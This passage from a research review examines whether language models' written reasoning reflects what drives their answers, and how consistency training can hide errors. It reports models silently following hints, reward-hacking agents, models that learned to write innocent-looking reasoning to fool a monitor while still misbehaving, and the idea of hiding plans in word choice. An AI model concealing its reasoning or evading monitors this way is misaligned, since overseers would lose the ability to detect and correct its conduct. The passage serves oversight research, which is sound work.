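
1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning names the hint as an influence.

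If the model switches without mentioning the hint, the written steps omit something that changed the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of this. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations supported the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

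*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

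Models without such training may do even worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) concludes that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues give its figures as 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length.

Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) or to a user's opinion (53.9 percent). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent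 of the final replies, so a tester who sees only the reply will miss most of them.

Such rates also depend on the scoring method. Young cites earlier work in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model may fail to acknowledge a hint for reasons other than bypass. Its answer may have switched by chance, which a tester can check by repeating the question without the hint. The model may also have responded to a pattern it cannot recognise as a hint. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a model shouldn't be expected to mention a feature it does not recognise.

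*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each hinted question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50 percent for two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked by black squares, the chance hardly rose for any of the three models as $k$ increased.

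This is limited reassurance to someone who reads a single response. Also, only 36 percent of the mentions the judge reported were real. If a judge wrongly reports a mention in 5 percent of responses, there is a 56 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 16 responses. The flat results for the other hints suggest that judge error isn't the whole explanation, unless the judge made more of these errors when the hint was an opinion.

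### Swapping in other reasoning

A hint can also affect the answer through the written steps without appearing in them. For example, it might lead the model to list only arguments for option A. To measure how much of the effect takes each route, Zaman and Srivastava swapped reasoning between runs:

1. Record the model's reasoning $c$ for the plain question $x$, and its reasoning $c_h$ for the hinted question $x_h$. Keep only cases where $c_h$ doesn't mention the hint.
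2. Combine the hinted question with the plain reasoning, and measure the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer.
3. Combine the plain question with the hinted reasoning, and measure it again.
4. Compare both with the plain question and plain reasoning.

The comparisons give a direct and an indirect effect, averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

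$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 percent at first, 30 percent when only the hint is added, and 50 percent when only the reasoning is swapped. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning than around it, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. An indirect effect near zero would suggest that the hint's influence bypasses the reasoning.

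When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, but whether it was larger than the direct effect varied by model and task. Metadata hints, which state the answer outright, mostly influenced the answer directly, while black squares mostly influenced it through the reasoning. In the larger Qwen3-32B, however, the reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer when the hint was in the metadata.

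A large indirect effect doesn't show that every step mattered. Lanham and colleagues note that a model almost always states its answer in the last steps of its reasoning. If the swapped text ends with "so the answer is A", the model may copy the A without using the earlier steps. A careful tester would remove that statement before swapping.

Any edit to the written reasoning may also change the model's behaviour just by making the text unusual. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to step into a conversation, reports that the raw share of changed decisions greatly overestimates reliance on reasoning, because disrupting the format alone changes behaviour. Compared with neutral filler text, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. A tester can use the same control by replacing the reasoning with filler of similar length and form.

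Replacing the reasoning with filler also tests whether reasoning helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots as filler and saw no gain in accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models benefited from filler after special training, so the result may not hold for every model.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests only edit text and compare outputs, without examining the process inside the model. A model could pass the tests even if entirely separate parameters produced its answers and its explanations. It could also contradict itself even if the same parameters produced both.

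To support the argument, they ran existing tests on 11 open models. On one task, between 1 and 65 percent of LLaMA-2-7B's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0 percent when they cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and 100 percent when they added a hint or paraphrased the reasoning.

This disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests are designed to detect different faults. GPT-2's scores differ because no edit changed its answer, which counts as a pass when the model ignores a hint and a failure when it ignores its own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues likewise designed each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning.

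A better reply is to claim only that the written steps affect the answer. They are part of its input, so if changing them changes the answer, they have a causal effect on it, which a match between two outputs would not show. Jia and Mu say only that the text constrains what comes next, and leave open whether it describes the model's internal computation. This reply works for truncation, inserted mistakes and swaps, but it is weaker for the hint test, which compares the model's behaviour with what the text mentions.

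Researchers can also address the objection by intervening on the model's activations. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about made-up names and had it follow chains of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached. They then tested one step in two ways. In the text test, they replaced the written name with another. In the patching test, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that name with those from a run where the model had written the other name. They counted a change only if the model gave the exact answer that the new name implied.

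Text editing succeeded in 88.2 percent of cases and patching in 76.9 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for patching at a random position. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model uses its steps, by up to 20 percentage points on the shortest chains. But patching may understate it, because they patched at layer 8 of 36 and the original name could still reach later tokens through the layers below. By either measure, most of the written steps affected the answer.

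The smaller Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit the pattern of written steps mattering more on harder tasks. Patching succeeded in 68.4 percent of cases on chains of two facts but in only 29.7 percent on chains of six, possibly because a weak model has more chances to make a mistake on a long chain before it reaches the predicted answer.

The two routes differ in where the model gets its information, but they may share components. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that a set of shared internal features had similar effects on the answer with and without written reasoning. A model may therefore use much the same mechanism whether it follows its written steps or bypasses them.

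### Incomplete reasoning as a monitoring tool

An overseer can use a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct if the text often reveals it, even if the text doesn't fully describe the computation. Barez and colleagues, who reject written reasoning as an explanation on its own, accept this use of it. They cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which written reasoning exposed agents that earned rewards by exploiting flaws in their tasks.

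The case that written reasoning produced the answer is strongest when the model can't do the task without written steps. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so the model must write out a long plan in text that a monitor can read. Barez and colleagues cite *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for this.

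Hint tests provide little evidence about whether a model would reveal a plan that it has to write out. Copying a suggested answer takes almost no computation, so the model can do it without writing anything about the hint. A model that acknowledges hints 25 percent of the time could reveal a complicated attack much more often. But even a model that has to write out its plan may omit a simple motive. For example, it could list every step for changing a file without giving the reason for the change.

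A monitor also gains from reading many traces. If a model reveals a bad habit in 25 percent of them, independently each time, 20 traces will expose it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 99.7\%$$

The figure is only 33 percent at a level of 2 percent, which is what Chen and colleagues found after training had rewarded the use of hints. It also assumes that the responses are independent, which is optimistic, because Zaman and Srivastava's small models hardly ever mentioned some kinds of hint, however many responses the researchers sampled.

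Jia and Mu are more pessimistic. They argue that monitoring the written reasoning reveals nothing on easy tasks, because the model's answer doesn't depend on it, and comes too late on hard ones, because mistakes have already spread. The second claim seems too strong. A mistake that spreads through the text is visible there, and a monitor can stop the answer from being used even if it can't stop the model from reaching it.

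A more serious threat is that a model could in principle encode information in its choice of words, so that harmless-looking reasoning carries a plan. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the model needed little information from the exact wording. Training can create the problem, though. According to Barez and colleagues, when Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

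Before relying on a monitor, an overseer should compare the model's accuracy on the task with and without written reasoning. If the model does almost as well without it, the model could do the task without writing down any steps for the monitor to read. The overseer has to repeat this comparison for each new model, because a stronger model may not need written steps for a task that requires them today. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model.

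## Reducing contradictions without losing the value of the check

A repair can remove a contradiction by correcting the wrong output or by changing the right output to match the wrong one. Both lower the contradiction rate by the same amount, so a repair can make a model look better while hiding its errors.

Suppose a model gives two linked yes/no answers, each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Training then cuts the contradiction rate from 18 to 2 percent and leaves the accuracy of both answers unchanged. The table shows the effect on 1,000 pairs of answers.

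| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 890 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Contradiction | 180 | 20 |
| Accuracy when the answers agree | 98.8% | 90.8% |

Training removed 160 contradictions, turning half into pairs of right answers and half into pairs of wrong ones. Answers that agree are now barely more accurate than a single answer, which is right 90 percent of the time. To keep the accuracy of agreeing answers at 98.8 percent, training would have to turn about 98.8 percent of those contradictions into pairs of right answers, which would raise the accuracy of each answer to 97.8 percent.

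A smaller gain in accuracy can improve the model and still weaken the check. If accuracy rose to 95 percent, both answers would be wrong in 40 pairs instead of 10, and agreeing answers would be right 95.9 percent of the time. Someone who reads only one answer would get a wrong one less often. An overseer who sends contradictions to an expert would send fewer cases but miss four times as many pairs of wrong answers.

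### Design choices

The simplest fix is to ask the model for only one of the linked answers and have a program derive the other from it. For example, a program can read the sign of 3 − 8 from the model's answer, so the sign and the answer will never disagree. But the program also copies any error in the sign, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

When a model's output is unreliable, it is better to derive that output from something the model didn't produce. OLMo-2-13B usually got the size of a negative answer right but dropped the sign. If a program compared the two numbers in the problem and set the sign accordingly, the share of fully correct answers would rise from 3.70 to 95.55 percent. Similarly, a program can report how many of 20 repeated answers match instead of asking the model how confident it is.

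A calculator removes errors in both sign and size, but the model can still enter the wrong problem, such as 8 − 3 instead of 3 − 8. Asking the model in a fresh conversation whether the result should be negative would catch this slip, but not a misreading that the model repeats there.

The model can solve the problem again before it judges the answer, which needs no activation repair. Its verdict then depends on the new solution, so the tester should count the verdict and the new solution as one piece of evidence.

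None of these repairs changes the model's weights, so the tester can still run the original check by asking for both outputs separately. After training, the tester can do this only if someone has kept the old model.

### Training on answers and verdicts that agree

Pres and colleagues describe a general objective that covers many kinds of consistency training. Let $\phi$ be 0 when a group of outputs obeys the rule that links them and −1 when it breaks the rule. Training then maximises

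$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

The average of $\phi$ is the negative of the contradiction rate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this average. The term $\mathcal{L}$ increases when the model matches correct data or earns an outside reward. Pres and colleagues include it to prevent trivial solutions, such as answering "yes" to two questions that must have the same answer. But it protects accuracy only on the kinds of question that the correct data cover. On other kinds, the model can satisfy $\phi$ by making the same mistake twice.

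Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), who measured generator-validator consistency, also tried to improve it without any labelled data. They had Alpaca-30B answer questions and judge its answers, kept only the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model to make both responses in those pairs more probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) + \log p_\theta(\text{verdict} \mid \text{request})\right]$$

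The request is the prompt that asks for a verdict. The procedure ran for three rounds, each using new pairs collected from the latest model. Training on all the pairs without the filter did not improve consistency.

The table gives averages over six tasks and the results for one of them. In that task, the model must change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result becomes 52.

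| | Original model | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks: consistency | 65.1% | 85.9% | 94.1% |
| Six tasks: quality of answers | 63.9% | 76.4% | 73.9% |
| Six tasks: accuracy of verdicts | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| Equation task: consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 97.0% |
| Equation task: accuracy of answers | 44.1% | 63.1% | 47.5% |
| Equation task: accuracy of verdicts | 97.0% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

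The first round improved both answers and verdicts. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that agreement filters for quality, because an answer the model also approves is more likely to be right. On factual questions, the pairs that agreed scored 10 percent higher than those that didn't. Later rounds raised consistency without a similar gain in accuracy, and on the equation task the answers lost most of their earlier improvement.

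The equation task, where the researchers asked for a wrong answer half the time, also shows signs of shared errors. If the model always produced a failing change when asked for one, the original model's accuracies imply a consistency of about 71 percent, which is what the researchers measured. Under the same assumption, the accuracies after three rounds imply only 72 percent, but the measured consistency was 97.0 percent. The model had most likely learned to approve its own failed attempts while still judging other equations well. The same calculation for ordinary arithmetic gives 74 percent, against a measured 96.5 percent. These gaps don't prove that the errors were shared, because the accuracy and consistency scores may come from different questions.

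Consistency also rose on material that the training had not covered. It went from 71.4 to 86.1 percent on a new set of factual questions, from 65.9 to 87.1 percent on new writing styles, and from 75.3 to 89.9 percent on new categories of harmful question. All three tests use the link between an answer and its verdict, so they don't show whether the training affects other links.

### Matching the ranking of answers

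A model's judgment of an answer may also conflict with how likely the model is to give that answer. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The paper measures the correlation between the model's score for an answer when generating it and its score for "Yes" when judging that answer.

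Their training takes two question-answer pairs, $w$ and $l$, where the model is clearly more likely to generate the answer in $w$. It then teaches the model to say "Yes" more readily to $w$ by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\bigr)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The model's own probabilities determine which pair should rank higher, so training on a confident error makes the model more likely to approve it.

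The correlation rose by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The table shows the correlation among right answers for Gemma-2-2B and how often the model's generation scores classified answers correctly. An answer counted as accepted if its first token ranked in the top 100.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generation accuracy before | Generation accuracy after |
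|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 54.8 | 87.5 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Replacing a word in context | 32.8 | 67.6 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Trivia questions | 19.4 | 56.8 | 88.6% | 44.5% |

The loss depends only on the probability of "Yes", but training also lowered generation accuracy because both outputs use the same weights. On the trivia questions, the share of right answers that the model approved also fell, from 63.7 to 39.8 percent. However, two Llama models with 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their generation accuracy on the last-word and trivia tasks.

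Transfer between tasks was unpredictable. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on trivia by 19.7 points, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 20.3. The improvement on categories carried over better to new wordings of the category task, where the correlation over right and wrong answers rose by 12 to 23 points.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

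Another link connects answers to the same question with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to give the same answer whether or not the user had suggested a wrong one. They compared two methods:

- Output training records the model's response to the plain question, then fine-tunes the model to give that response when the question includes the suggestion.
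- Activation training leaves the response alone and makes the activations on the two prompts more alike.

For activation training, the loss is the average squared distance between the residual stream $h$ on the prompt with the cue and the original model's residual stream on the plain prompt, over all layers and the tokens that end both prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(\text{with cue}) - h_{\theta_0}(\text{plain}) \rVert^2\right]$$

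The researchers trained the model on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tested it on MMLU, which was not among them. "Resists" is how often the model avoided the wrong option the user had suggested. "Accuracy" is how often it answered correctly when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Resists: before | Resists: output training | Resists: activation training | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: output training | Accuracy: activation training |
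|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, while Gemini improved less and lost a little accuracy. The two methods had different effects on Gemma 3 4B's activations. During output training, the model's answers to the paired prompts became more alike, but its activations on them moved further apart. More consistent answers therefore don't mean that the model processes the two prompts more similarly.

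The training can also teach a model to ignore too much. When Irpan and colleagues used output training against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, their success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one test. But the share of harmless requests Gemini answered on another test fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. These requests were written to look harmful, so ordinary users would see less of this effect.

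Both methods use the response to the plain prompt as the standard, whether or not it is right. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model had refused the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave seven open models faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Activation training reduced cheating on tasks in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. But it reduced agreement with users' wrong answers in only 2 of 20 runs, and on average raised it by 18.8 points.

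Africa and Mani think their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their models already tended to agree with users, so the responses used as the standard often contained that fault. The researchers also suggest that consistency training disrupts the many different forms that cheating took, whereas agreeing with the user is a single stable habit. Most of the increase occurred in models without instruction tuning. They recommend testing for such faults again after consistency training.

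Output training can also repair one link while weakening another. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined two models after such training. When a cue still changed their answers, both models mentioned it much less often than before. The target response came from a prompt without the cue, so the training penalised any mention of it. This would worsen results on the hint test and leave people who read the reasoning with less evidence of what influenced the answer.

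Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the choice of answer. Let $p$ be the share of responses that follow the cue when it is present, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that pick the same option without it, and $T$ equal 1 if a particular response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that response is

$$-(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

If the shares are 40 and 5 percent, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that resists it earns +0.14. The reasoning can mention the cue without penalty.

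Imran and colleagues trained the models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, both methods reduced the influence of the new cues about equally. For GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced their influence on average, and output training made one cue more influential. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, though GPT OSS 20B mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for output training, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of every question.

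### Training stated confidence to match repeated answers

In April 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli reported in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects its repeated answers. The plan was preregistered, meaning that Cacioli fixed the method and the criteria for success in advance:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions.
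2. Set a target confidence from the number of right answers, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten.
3. Keep only the questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer with the target confidence.

The attempt failed. The AUROC of the model's ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is almost chance, and its accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. Cacioli blames step 3, which removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a low target. The model could therefore do well in training by always stating 95 percent.

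In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token. A control that shuffled the targets between questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

The ratings were still crude, with almost every answer rated either 5 or 95 percent. Answers rated 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those rated 95 percent were right 77.1 percent of the time, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, with or without the filter, so the filter can't be the main cause of the loss.

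The new ratings also transferred weakly to MMLU, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, but this gain is hard to interpret because the model had begun to answer in a different format. The whole result comes from one training run on one small model and needs replication.

The training targets count right answers, so computing them requires an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its sample agreement would be 100 percent but its target would be 5 percent. Using the key makes the training better, because targets based on agreement alone would have taught the model to be confident in its repeated errors. But the AUROC of 0.999 reported for the ten samples also depends on the key, so a tester without one could not get that result from agreement alone.

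### Training models to explain their computations

The most ambitious repair trains a model to report what happens inside a network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability experiments to produce the correct reports. If $T(M, q)$ is the experimental answer to question $q$ about a model $M$, the training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(T(M,q) \mid q)\right]$$

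They trained models, which they call explainers, on three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If activations from another prompt replaced these ones, would the output change, and to what?
- If the hint were removed from this multiple-choice question, would the answer change, and to what?

The model being explained stays fixed, so its accuracy doesn't change. Because the explainer is either a separately trained copy of that model or a different model, it is not strictly describing itself. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions for the last two kinds of question.

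| Model being explained | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Each model was explained best by a copy of itself, so the advantage can't come from one model being a better explainer in general. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but similarity between the models could also explain it, as in the earlier studies of introspection. For descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, a judge model gave the copy 76.2 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B 77.0, and Qwen3-8B 70.3. Predictions about replaced activations and removed hints need the same comparison with a closely related model.

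The result for hints also seems to conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that models trained to predict the effects of prompt changes did no better on themselves than on each other. One possible reason is that the hint questions need only a single-letter answer. A copy of the model can work out which letter it would choose without the hint, which another model can't do as well. This kind of simulation may be of little use for longer behaviour.

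Explainers trained on individual features could also describe whole activation vectors, which they had not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on these, compared with 38.9 for a method that reuses the description of the most similar feature from the training data. The researchers trained separate explainers for the three kinds of question, so the results don't show that learning to answer one kind improves answers to the others.

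This training has an advantage over rewarding agreement. Its targets come from experiments on the model, so a report can't score well just by matching another of the model's statements. Li, Guo and colleagues still warn that in high-stakes cases such reports need checking against more rigorous methods. An explainer that is right 83 percent of the time words its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't identify the errors from the wording.

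### Held-out links and outside answers

A low contradiction rate on the trained link shows that the training reached its target, but not whether the model's answers improved. To test for improvement, a tester can use a held-out link, one that the training did not use. For example, if a model learned to approve its own sums, the tester can ask in a fresh conversation whether 7 + 8 is odd or what 15 − 8 is. If contradictions disappear only on the trained link, the model has probably learned to make its verdict follow its answer.

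Fewer contradictions on a held-out link are more encouraging, but shared errors can spread there too, lowering the contradiction rate without improving the answers. To find out whether the answers improved, the tester needs to check them against a source outside the model, such as a calculation, a measurement or an expert's judgement. A closely related model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes.

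A modest number of known answers can be enough. In the example at the start of this section, about 2 of 200 agreeing pairs would be wrong before training and 18 after it. That difference is large enough to see, even though the model seems greatly improved when judged by its contradiction rate.

### Judging a repair

The tester should keep the original model and choose the held-out links and the questions with known answers before the repair begins. The same questions then serve for both models:

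1. Measure the accuracy of each output separately. An average over several tasks can hide a case like the equation task, where answers were only 3.4 points more accurate after three rounds of training.
2. Measure the contradiction rate on the trained link and the held-out links, and compare each with its noise floor.
3. Measure how strongly the errors are correlated. When both yes/no answers have accuracy $p$ and the contradiction rate is $d$, the correlation is

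$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

4. Calculate how often agreeing answers are right. In the opening example, $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.89 and agreement loses its value. But $\rho$ would also rise, to 0.53, if accuracy reached 97.8 percent and agreement kept its value, so a higher correlation is not enough to reject a repair.
5. Repeat the test of mechanism on the repaired model, by disturbing the components behind each output and checking whether the other changes. Results from the original model may no longer apply, since output training moved activations apart while bringing answers together.

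If the repair improves accuracy but makes agreement less informative, the overseer can take answers from the repaired model and the second output from the original. The two models may still share many errors, so the overseer needs to repeat the same measurements on this combination before relying on it.
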